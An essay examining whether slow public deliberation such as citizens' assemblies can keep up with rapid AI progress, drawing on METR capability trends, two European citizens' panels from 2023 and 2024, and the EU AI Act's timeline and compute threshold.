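# Whether slow public deliberation can keep pace with rapid change in AI

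## The objection: how long assemblies take and how fast AI changes

Public deliberation is structured discussion in which people learn about a question, weigh reasons together and then form a judgment. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that studies a public question and makes recommendations. British Columbia held the first in 2004, on how the province should elect its legislature. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 led to a referendum on the abortion clause of the constitution. Public bodies and researchers have since put questions about artificial intelligence to similar groups, but critics doubt that the method can work for AI. An assembly takes months or more, while frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, changes within weeks or months, so critics think the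 advice is out of date when it arrives.

The objection rests on two speeds, and on an assumption about what the faster one does to the product of the slower one.

### How an assembly works and how long it takes

An assembly begins when a public authority commissions it and writes its mandate, which sets the members' question and powers. Organisers then recruit members, most commonly by posting 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random and drawing a second sample from the people who accept, so that the members match the population in gender, age, location and social background.

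Česnulaitytė describes the stages that follow in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies). The members first learn from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, who speak to them and answer questions. They can often ask for other speakers if they feel something is missing. Then they discuss the evidence and trade-offs with trained facilitators and draft recommendations together. All the members vote, usually by majority, and the final report often includes a minority view. Finally, the authority owes the members an official response explaining what it accepts and rejects, though it has no duty to accept anything.

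The six citizens' assemblies in the OECD's data met for 18.8 days on average, spread over 47 weeks from first meeting to last. Citizens' juries, also called citizens' panels, go through the same phases with fewer people and averaged 4.1 days over five weeks. These figures exclude the work before the first meeting. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that 48% of the cases with a known preparation time needed 12 weeks or more, and nearly all needed at least five.

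The OECD's average of 47 weeks rests on only six cases, and "assembly" is used for bodies of very different lengths and designs. The OECD's analysts reclassified five self-described citizens' assemblies as juries because their design was closer to a jury's. Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, asks for at least 30 hours over four days and prefers 45 hours or more. A body can therefore meet Involve's minimum for an assembly in about as many days as the OECD's average jury, although Involve notes that some assemblies run for six months or longer. The OECD's data are also getting old. They cover 289 cases, whereas DemocracyNext's *New Paper: Deliberative Muscles & AI* puts the worldwide total of deliberative processes at more than 1,000. The 47-week average is best read as a historical baseline for longer assemblies.

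Most of those 47 weeks have no meetings, since 18.8 days is less than 6% of the time. Organisers use the gaps to find the extra speakers and papers that members request, and Involve considers time for reflection between meetings essential. But some formats have no gaps. "Planning cells", a German design that cities use mainly for urban planning, averaged 3.2 consecutive days. So the length of an assembly is partly a choice, though preparation may be harder to shorten than the gaps between meetings.

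### How fast frontier AI changes

The speed of AI change is usually measured with estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. It runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

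In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a process that lasts T months. An average assembly takes 47 weeks, plus 12 weeks of preparation, or about 13.6 months in total. With a doubling time of about 3.6 months, horizons would double 3.8 times in that period, a roughly 14-fold increase. An average jury takes five weeks, or 3.9 months with the same preparation, which is enough for about one doubling. The 12 weeks of preparation alone would allow three quarters of a doubling.

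The result for an assembly depends heavily on the trend used. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling every 196.5 days over its whole record and every 130.8 days for models since 2023.

| Body | Preparation and meetings | Growth if horizons double every 196.5 days | Every 130.8 days | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 12 + 47 weeks | 4-fold | 9-fold | 14-fold |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 12 + 5 weeks | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold |

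The choice of trend makes little difference for a jury but more than triples the estimate for an assembly, so the objection to assemblies is much stronger now than it would have been on the older figures.

If organisers had begun work on an assembly in March 2025 and it had taken the average time, it would have reported around the start of May 2026. The officials who wrote its question would have known models with a horizon of about an hour. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable with METR's tasks.

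### What the doubling time does and does not measure

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, including for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would put the growth during an average assembly between 11-fold and 18-fold. The horizons of particular models are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

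One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), warned against several common misreadings of the horizon. It measures tasks by the hours of human work they take, not by how long an AI can work alone. It also varies by type of task. In 2025, horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the horizon does not double the work that people can hand over, because more capable systems tend to fail in more complicated ways, and each failure takes longer to fix. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A fourteen-fold rise in the horizon therefore does not mean that AI has become fourteen times as clever or dangerous.

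Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR also gave models some tasks that call for judgment. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

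Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If he is right, the change that reaches actual workplaces during an assembly is well short of 14-fold, though a panel on AI in offices or schools would still have to take it into account.

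None of these figures shows how quickly a recommendation becomes outdated. Most recommendations combine a judgment about what matters with a belief about the facts, and METR's curve bears directly only on the belief. Suppose a panel wants hospitals to tell patients when a machine has drafted their diagnosis, because patients have a right to know. That reason applies equally to a model with a one-hour horizon and one with a 27-hour horizon. But if the panel accepts letting software agents work unsupervised because members heard that the agents fail at anything longer than an hour, one or two doublings of the horizon could make that advice wrong. Sometimes growth even strengthens the advice, as when members ask for outside testing because they fear that systems will become more capable.

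*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on this division. It gives assemblies the job of judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. That job doesn't usually require members to diagnose an urgent technical incident, so the essay treats their slowness as an asset. The worked sum therefore gives a rough idea of how far the facts may change while the members meet, and how much damage this does depends on the question they were asked.

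### Institutions that cannot speed up

AI has so far advanced by steady doubling, but in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect technology in general to accelerate, which would make it harder for deliberation to keep pace. They observe that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster. Once AI does about as much research as humans, the combined total will grow at something like the AI rate. They think a century's worth of technological development will then likely take place in less than a decade.

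MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up while thinking, talking and learning stayed at human speed and many institutions kept to fixed schedules. They call this asymmetric acceleration, and it has the same effect as slowing people down. They compare it to going through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. If the events of that century were instead compressed tenfold, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide on his answer to Khrushchev.

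Their example of a fixed schedule is a key 2020 meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, held almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the US drug regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Thinking harder would not have shortened that delay. An assembly has many similar delays, such as waiting for replies to postal invitations, for weekends when members are free, and for another expert when members request one. If technology advanced ten times faster, a 59-week assembly would span as much technological change as used to take eleven years.

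MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error". They expect AI advisers to help a good deal, but human brains and institutional calendars would still limit how fast deliberation can go.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale (2026)* argues that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand one another's views and revise their own. A process that cuts this time loses the changes of mind that give deliberation its democratic value. *Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* adds that countries that keep to human decision cycles may forgo many of AI's advantages and fall behind those that do not. It suggests using AI agents that learn a population's values and respond on its behalf, but leaves open how such agents would stay legitimate. In *Governing rapid technological change (2025)*,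 a multi-round survey of experts on European policy, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

Supporters of deliberation concede part of this objection. The OECD chapter by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprints guidance from the Kettering Foundation, an American research body, that an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it needs an immediate response or is purely technical. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, calls them "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale". Its *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz said that AI is advancing faster than any previous innovation. She took this as a reason for more democratic control.

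It is less clear how much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case applies today, because they describe a period that had not begun when they wrote. A METR study of November 2026, which Newsroom America mentions, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at one company, Anthropic. That is far short of a tenfold speed-up of technology as a whole, though the AI industry is where the first signs of one would be expected. MacAskill and Moorhouse also advise societies to prepare now, because some remedies, such as agreements on sharing power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only before the acceleration starts. If there will be no time for long deliberation later, that is a reason to hold assemblies soon rather than give up on them.

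### Too early or too late

The complaint is older than AI, and scholars of law and technology call it the pacing problem. Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, so rules come late or fit a product people no longer use. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a collection of essays, finds parliaments, governments and regulators all struggling with this. Even the European Union's AI Act, which was written for this technology, has run into delays. An assembly's own work takes time, and officials then need more time to turn its advice into rules. The OECD's figure of 47 weeks leaves out that second stage.

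Starting early does not solve the problem of slow deliberation, for a reason David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In what is called Collingridge's dilemma, people can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, firms and habits have grown up around it and change has become difficult.

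Speeding up deliberation may not be enough, because a panel that meets too early lacks the same facts whether it takes a weekend or a year. When a technology spreads within months, the time between meeting too early and meeting too late may be shorter than an assembly takes.

### Four ways advice fails with time

"Out of date" can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

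Advice is late if it arrives after the decision it should have informed. A panel on whether a company may release a model gives late advice if it reports a week after the release, even if every fact in its report is still correct. Whether advice is late depends on the decision-makers' schedule and not directly on METR's doubling time.

A recommendation has an outdated premise when a factual assumption behind it is no longer true. The worked sum concerns this failure, which is also the one critics of assemblies usually have in mind. It is easy to overcount, because almost any report on AI contains some statement that is no longer true. An outdated premise undermines a recommendation only if the members would have decided otherwise had they known about the change.

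A faded subject is a topic that has lost its importance by the time a panel publishes its recommendations. For example, a panel might spend its weekends on a product that most people then abandon. Nobody needs the advice by then, even if it is sound and its premises are true.

A rule has an outgrown definition when its wording no longer covers what it was meant to govern. For example, a rule for programs that answer questions may not cover programs that send emails and spend money for their users. Broad wording lowers this risk but makes the rule somewhat less clear. In the European expert survey, one respondent found the AI Act's definitions too broad and ambiguous, while others saw this as a sign that the law would last.

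The remedies can conflict, much as Collingridge would have expected. Convening a panel early helps it report on time but makes its premises more likely to prove wrong. If organisers wait for the facts to settle, the decision may go ahead without the panel.

Defenders of public deliberation have five replies. Assembly members can settle principles, such as aims, limits and who decides, and leave others to update the technical details. A government can keep a standing panel, a permanent citizens' body whose members rotate, instead of setting up a new one for each question. Organisers can ask the public only questions whose answers will last, such as how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit. They can also deliberate faster, online or with AI's help, an approach that the political theorist Hélène Landemore has worked out in detail while conceding that time may be short. Or the public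 can decide that AI development should slow down, rather than taking its pace as given.

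## Two one-off panels checked against later events: virtual worlds in 2023 and AI in 2024

Two European citizens' panels on digital technology are now old enough to compare with later events. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and carries them out, convened one on virtual worlds in 2023. Belgium convened the other, on AI, in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU governments. Each panel met for three weekends over about eight weeks and then dissolved, so its members could not revise their advice as the technology changed.

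### The 2023 panel on virtual worlds

A virtual world is a lasting three-dimensional online space where people can meet, work, trade or play, often through a headset. Supporters of the "metaverse" imagined a network of such worlds, and in 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta to match. Officials in Brussels shared some of the excitement. In 2022 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, called the metaverse a pressing challenge. Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, Brussels researchers who attended all the weekends of both panels, recount this in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026).

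The European Commission asked the members what "vision, principles, and actions should guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". According to its final report on the process, *European Citizens’ Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), recruiters in most countries dialled random telephone numbers, and on average 4.46% of people accepted. The target was 150 members, a third of them aged 16 to 25. Attendance fell from 139 at the first weekend to 135 at the second and 127 at the third.

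The members began in Brussels on 24 February 2023, where they tried out the equipment and made collages of good and bad futures. In March they met online as avatars. *Here's what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse*, by Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run the panel, describes them gathering outside a digital copy of the Commission's offices. They finished in Brussels on 23 April by voting on 23 recommendations, which they based on eight values such as freedom of choice and health. The recommendations ranged from familiar measures, such as EU funding and teacher training, to more inventive ones, such as an international police force for virtual worlds and a colour-coded door at the entrance to each platform to show how much personal data it might share.

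The European Commission published its strategy, *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023), on 11 July, 11 weeks after the panel's last day. It had announced the initiative in its work programme for the year and held the panel before publishing the strategy, so the advice came in time. The strategy lists ten actions, with deadlines or starting dates no later than mid-2024. Among other things, the Commission promised to promote the panel members' eight values, support research on health effects and write a guide to people's rights in virtual worlds. In an annexed staff document, officials listed five of the panel's 23 recommendations as addressed by these actions. The five concerned funding, forums for companies and researchers, teacher training, health, and the EU's role as a pioneer, and did not include the police force or the coloured door.

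### Whether the metaverse was a faded subject

The Commission's strategy quoted a forecast that the world market for virtual worlds would grow from €27 billion in 2022 to over €800 billion by 2030. The Commission also expected extended reality, which includes virtual-reality headsets, to create 860,000 jobs in Europe by 2025.

Public attention was already moving to generative AI, which produces text and images on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 12 weeks before the panel's first meeting, and generative AI soon became the technology that companies and governments talked about. A panel that met for a single weekend in February 2023 would have had the same problem, because officials had picked the topic before the members arrived. According to Petit and Oleart, officials picked topics from the policy files that departments had open at the time.

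Meta's later decisions are the best evidence that the subject faded. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had asked its metaverse group for deeper cuts than other groups, because the industry-wide competition it once expected had not appeared. A month later, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026), Meta began cutting more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, its division for headsets and virtual worlds, and moving resources to AI wearables and phone features. In March 2026 it decided to drop Horizon Worlds, its virtual world, from its headsets. It partly reversed this within days, but by November it was removing the Worlds feed from its mobile app for some users, as Luna reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (2026).

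Meta's Reality Labs division also lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which took its total losses towards $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). These losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the division also develops smart glasses, and part of the money went into the products that are replacing the metaverse in Meta's plans.

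Other evidence suggests that interest in virtual worlds has continued. In September 2026, Wheatley described Meta's latest device as an attempt at revival in *Meta tries to resurrect the metaverse with its new VR Glasses*. Wählisch (2026) argues in *The Metaverse is Dead. Long Live the Hype* that the field regularly drops a worn-out label and carries on under new ones, such as spatial computing and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of real objects). He notes that in 2007 the research firm Gartner expected 80% of active internet users to have a presence in a virtual world by the end of 2011. That forecast was badly wrong, but Second Life, the best-known virtual world of that time, still had about 750,000 monthly users in 2023. Governments have also remained interested. Wählisch cites an OECD count of 53 policies on immersive technology in 23 countries and the EU, about 70% of them introduced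 since 2020.

The metaverse that companies promised in 2021, a shared world where ordinary people would spend much of their time, has largely faded, but the technologies behind it have not. Similarly, some of what the members recommended still applies and some does not. One of their values was that using virtual worlds should be a free choice, with no disadvantage for people who stay out. The same principle makes sense for AI, where it is arguably more urgent. The coloured door, however, only works in a three-dimensional world that people can walk into. Glasses with an AI assistant have also outgrown the Commission's definition of virtual worlds as persistent, immersive environments. A rule using that definition would probably miss a device that films the street and answers its wearer's questions.

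The members expected change and recommended that the Commission review the relevant ethical and technical guidelines at least every two years, sending any changes to the European Parliament for approval. A fixed review schedule is useful because nobody has to predict what will change. The Commission has since said this recommendation influenced XR4Human, an EU-funded project that is writing a code of conduct for the industry. The code may be worthwhile, but it doesn't provide the regular review that the members recommended.

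### The 2024 panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry sent 16,200 invitations on 9 January 2024, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 members by lot on 29 January. They met on three weekends between 24 February and 21 April, and only three dropped out. On the last day they approved nine key messages, which appear in the Belgian EU presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The process took almost 15 weeks from the invitations to the approved text.

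This was too late for the EU's AI Act. Negotiators had reached a political deal on the law on 9 December 2023, a month before the invitations went out and 11 weeks before the first weekend, so running the panel faster could not have closed the gap.

The panel could still influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, the list of priorities that heads of government adopt every five years. Petit and Oleart explain that the organisers hoped to do this by influencing what Belgium said in the discussions. That fits one of the members' questions, which was about what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members presented their report on 25 May and the leaders adopted the agenda on 27 June, so officials had about a month to use it. Petit and Oleart do not trace any part of the agenda to the panel.

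The organisers also tried to keep the panel's work from becoming outdated. They asked for a vision of how AI should develop in Europe rather than recommendations to particular institutions, and they left out how the technology works. They wrote that AI was advancing so fast that they wanted to keep members away from technical points that "could quickly become obsolete". This was close to a principle-level mandate, except that the organisers did not say who should work out the technical details.

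### How the Belgian report has aged

The members approved their text more than two and a half years ago. At the rate METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, time horizons would have grown about 160-fold since then. The report is therefore a hard test of the objection that AI changes too fast for deliberation to keep up.

| What the members wrote | Premise in April 2024 | Position by late 2026 | Verdict |
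|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably change about 60% of workers' jobs, and 7% of jobs will disappear | The members credited the IMF and noted that specialists had no accurate forecast | The figures have no date attached, so the job market cannot yet confirm or refute them | Survives because it is vague |
| AI should help people without replacing them | AI would take over some tasks and some whole jobs | Public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so employers could replace more work | Lasted as a principle, but gives little guidance |
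| The EU should treat deepfakes as high risk | The AI Act rated them low risk | A directive of May 2024 tells EU countries to make publishing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime | Concern lasted; lawmakers met part of it another way |
| Labels for AI-generated images should come quickly | People could hardly tell real images from fake ones | The AI Act contains labelling duties, with August 2026 as their original start date | Lasted, but lawmakers had already agreed to it |
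| Apps could carry an ecological score | Climate targets overlooked AI's use of energy and materials | The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document energy use, which is not a score for users | Aim lasted; the proposal was only to explore the idea |
| AI monopolies are unsustainable | A few mostly non-European companies controlled development | A few American companies still make the strongest public models | Premise held; the demand is too vague to test |
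| In medicine, people should make the final decision | People and AI both make mistakes, but only people can answer for them | More accurate AI does not change who is accountable | Lasted as a principle |

None of the seven messages depends on a premise that has clearly become false. That is better than we would expect from the critics' objection, but the messages held up for different reasons, and only some of those reasons reflect well on the members.

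One way to tell a principle from a vague statement is to ask what it rules out. The members wrote that AI must not prescribe medicine on its own, because someone has to be accountable. A health minister who let AI prescribe without a doctor would clearly be contradicting that recommendation, however good the AI was. The members also argued for keeping doctors involved because AI may overlook something a doctor would notice. That reason could weaken as the systems improve, but accountability would still support the recommendation.

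The message on monopolies is much harder to go against, because the members did not say what market share is too large or what governments should do about it. They acknowledged in a note that they had not reached a fully developed view on economic power, and they proposed a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

"Help people without replacing them" falls somewhere in between. It expresses a real value, and an employer who dismissed all its staff and bought software would violate it. But managers who cut one job in ten and gave the remaining workers better tools could quote the same message in their defence. The members expected some jobs to disappear, and they did not say which losses governments should prevent or how.

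The job figures need the most care. The 60% matches an IMF estimate from January 2024 of the share of jobs in advanced economies that AI could affect. The IMF thought about half of those jobs might benefit. The members reported the figure as the share of jobs that AI would probably change, which is a somewhat stronger claim. They gave no country or date for the 7%, so employment statistics from 2026 could not show it was wrong.

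The members disagreed with EU policy most clearly in their message on deepfakes. They were surprised that the AI Act rated deepfakes low risk, and they worried about elections, damaged reputations and fake nude images. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, attended the launch and reports in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that speakers debated whether the Act already classed some political uses of deepfakes as high risk. The members' premise that the Act rated deepfakes low risk was therefore open to dispute from the start. Three weeks after the panel's last weekend, the EU adopted a directive on violence against women that covers only part of what worried the members. EU countries have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

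The most outdated passage is the organisers' account of testing whether AI could summarise the discussions. They described GPT-4-32k as the most advanced version of GPT, with a "very large" capacity of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for instructions, transcript and answer together. Leading models can now take in a million tokens. The members' messages did not depend on such details, so the organisers were probably wise to keep them from the members.

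The members also wrote that the EU should decide faster because AI was evolving so quickly, and that the EU's many institutions and levels of power held it back. They wanted governments to have independent experts who knew as much as the industry, with elected politicians making the final decision. To avoid delays in using those experts, they advised against "long processes such as expert committees" and preferred more flexible collaboration. Yet they also wanted another citizens' panel on economic power and, in general, a democratic approach involving as many people as possible. They did not explain how to combine that with quicker decisions.

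### Whether slowness was what limited the panels

Petit and Oleart explain the panels' small effect differently. They call both panels "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution creates the illusion of acting on the public's behalf when the public's views have no real chance of changing what it does. In their account, the organisers' framing limited what members could discuss, the procedure kept them within those limits, and the results matched existing EU policy. They accept that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons, but they object that large technology companies had lobbied heavily over this policy, so the panels gave democratic approval to positions that industry had helped to write. If they are right, a faster panel would only have given the same approval sooner.

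Much of their evidence comes from what they saw at the panel's sessions. The question about "desirable and fair virtual worlds" presupposed that someone should build them. The first benefit listed in the members' information kit was trying on clothes while shopping online. The organisers played a promotional video about the carmaker Renault's industrial metaverse and offered no criticism of it. On the first weekend, an improvised theatre group gave comic answers to members' questions alongside the experts' answers. On the last weekend, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

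At the Belgian panel, Petit and Oleart counted more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and noted that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. They also report that the organisers worried about how critical the members were of AI and changed the speakers for the final weekend to restore the balance. In the organisers' own survey, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale over the course of the panel, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers saw this as proof that panels transform people's attitudes. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from the choice of speakers.

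Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the results. They write that only one of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds mentioned binding legislation, but that count looks too low. In the recommendation about the coloured door, members asked for new regulations to make it mandatory for companies, and in another they wanted legislation to keep countries that ignore EU labour law out of the EU market. Petit and Oleart also find little concern for social and environmental effects in the Belgian report. Yet the Belgian members devoted a whole message to the environment, proposed fines for suppliers of wasteful AI applications and treated a universal basic income as a valid option. They also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems from the market. They did ask for more private investment and light taxation, so the report is mixed, but it does not simply repeat EU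 policy.

Before the study appeared, the organisers explained in the Belgian report that they had avoided an opening lecture on what AI is because it would have imposed a framework on the members. Instead, the members chose the themes and the speakers responded to them. Petit and Oleart think this left a gap, which product demonstrations and a reading list with books by technology executives then filled. Both accounts are plausible. Davies, who had no part in running the panel, found that the members had discussed economic power and monopolies in depth, which suggests they could raise awkward subjects.

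In *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action*, a web page about the virtual worlds panel, European Commission officials claim that the panel's recommendations "directly inspired" the strategy. *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an article on Bürgerrat, a German website about citizens' assemblies, similarly calls the strategy "largely inspired" by them. The Commission matches later projects to particular recommendations. For instance, it links the proposed police force to an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency, that tracks crime in virtual worlds, though this is much smaller than what the members asked for. These matches also don't show that the projects needed the panel, since the Commission had launched its coalition with the virtual-reality industry in September 2022, five months before the members first met.

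Belgium's prime minister called the report an important first step and told the members that it was now up to politicians to continue, according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the foreign ministry's account of the closing event. AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations that took part, also reported that policymakers had promised to follow up. Neither account names a decision that the report would change.

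The virtual worlds panel supports Petit and Oleart's argument better than the Belgian one does. Its advice arrived on time, so slowness cannot explain why the five recommendations that officials said they would act on were mostly close to things the Commission already did, such as funding research and meeting with industry. In the Belgian case, timing was also a factor, because the members' strongest criticism concerned a law whose text negotiators had already settled. Petit and Oleart's method cannot separate the two causes, because they had no similar panel with a more open question for comparison and could follow only the French-speaking working groups at the Belgian panel.

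The organisers told members to write broad visions so that the text would last. A vision that commits no particular official to anything is unlikely to go out of date, but it is probably also easier to ignore. The organisers described the result as "a message to society, not just political players", and Petit and Oleart quote the same words as a sign that the panel was never meant to serve a concrete policy aim.

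The start date and the topic mattered more than the eight weeks of meetings. If the Commission had put AI rather than virtual worlds to its 2023 panel, the members would have finished on 23 April, 33 weeks before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The negotiators could still have changed the text in response to a demand to treat deepfakes as high risk.

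## Whether laws and expert reports keep up better: the EU AI Act and the International AI Safety Report

Negotiators took more than two years to agree on the AI Act, which they did before the Belgian panel first met. Defenders of public deliberation can therefore reply that slowness is not particular to lay people, since parliaments and expert bodies are also slow when they take care. The AI Act and the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the science by more than 100 experts, are good tests of that reply because both were designed to be updated as AI changed.

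### Seven years from proposal to full effect

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses would be. A model that can write essays, computer code and legal letters has no single use, so it fits this scheme badly. OpenAI released ChatGPT while EU governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

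| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models take on their duties |
| 27 July 2026 | An amendment postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
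| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties with fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The slow start had one benefit. If lawmakers had finished within eighteen months, they would probably have passed a law without a chapter on general-purpose models, and would soon have had to amend it.

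The later delays came largely from work that lawmakers had left to others. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. These standards matter to developers because the law presumes that a company following one complies. The standards bodies missed the deadline and then a second one in August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. National governments were late as well. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervision.

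With the standards missing, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Parliament voted for the change on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and it took effect six days before the first of those rules would have applied. The process took eight months, about three quarters of the time over which an average citizens' assembly meets. The amendment mainly moved dates, but it also banned some further AI practices and eased the requirements for certain businesses (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only delayed the problem, which is that its original requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding.

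If citizens settle the principles and leave the details to specialists, the details could still cause delays. Lawmakers had agreed on the principles of the EU AI Act by the end of 2023, but the law was then delayed because the details were not ready.

### A threshold that officials can change

The chapter on general-purpose models has better mechanisms for updating. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Because models are always compared with the current leaders, the category changes as the technology advances.

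Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers added a threshold based on training computation. The law presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). In early 2025 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation implies. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It then considers factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools that the model can operate, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

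Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. They call it an "initial threshold" in a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and say it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can adjust it by delegated act, a rule it writes itself under a power in the main law. Parliament and governments don't negotiate the text, but either can block it within three months. The Commission can also add other measures of capability.

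A code of practice gives the most detailed guidance on how developers can meet their duties. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote it using comments from about 1,000 participants. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the law required the code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission's AI Office published it on 10 July. That was ten weeks late and only 23 days before the duties began.

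The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. At METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons would grow about 100-fold in two years. Updates also need the companies' consent, since the European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign each new version and that they can withdraw at any time. An analysis published on artificialintelligenceact.eu when the code was nearly finished called for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases.

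### Why the number aged and the duties did not

Pinsent Masons, another law firm, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to explain the trouble with counting operations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) active for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

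That is a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained the model further in step-by-step reasoning and released the result, R1, in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models of the time on math and coding tests, but the law did not presume that it carried systemic risk.

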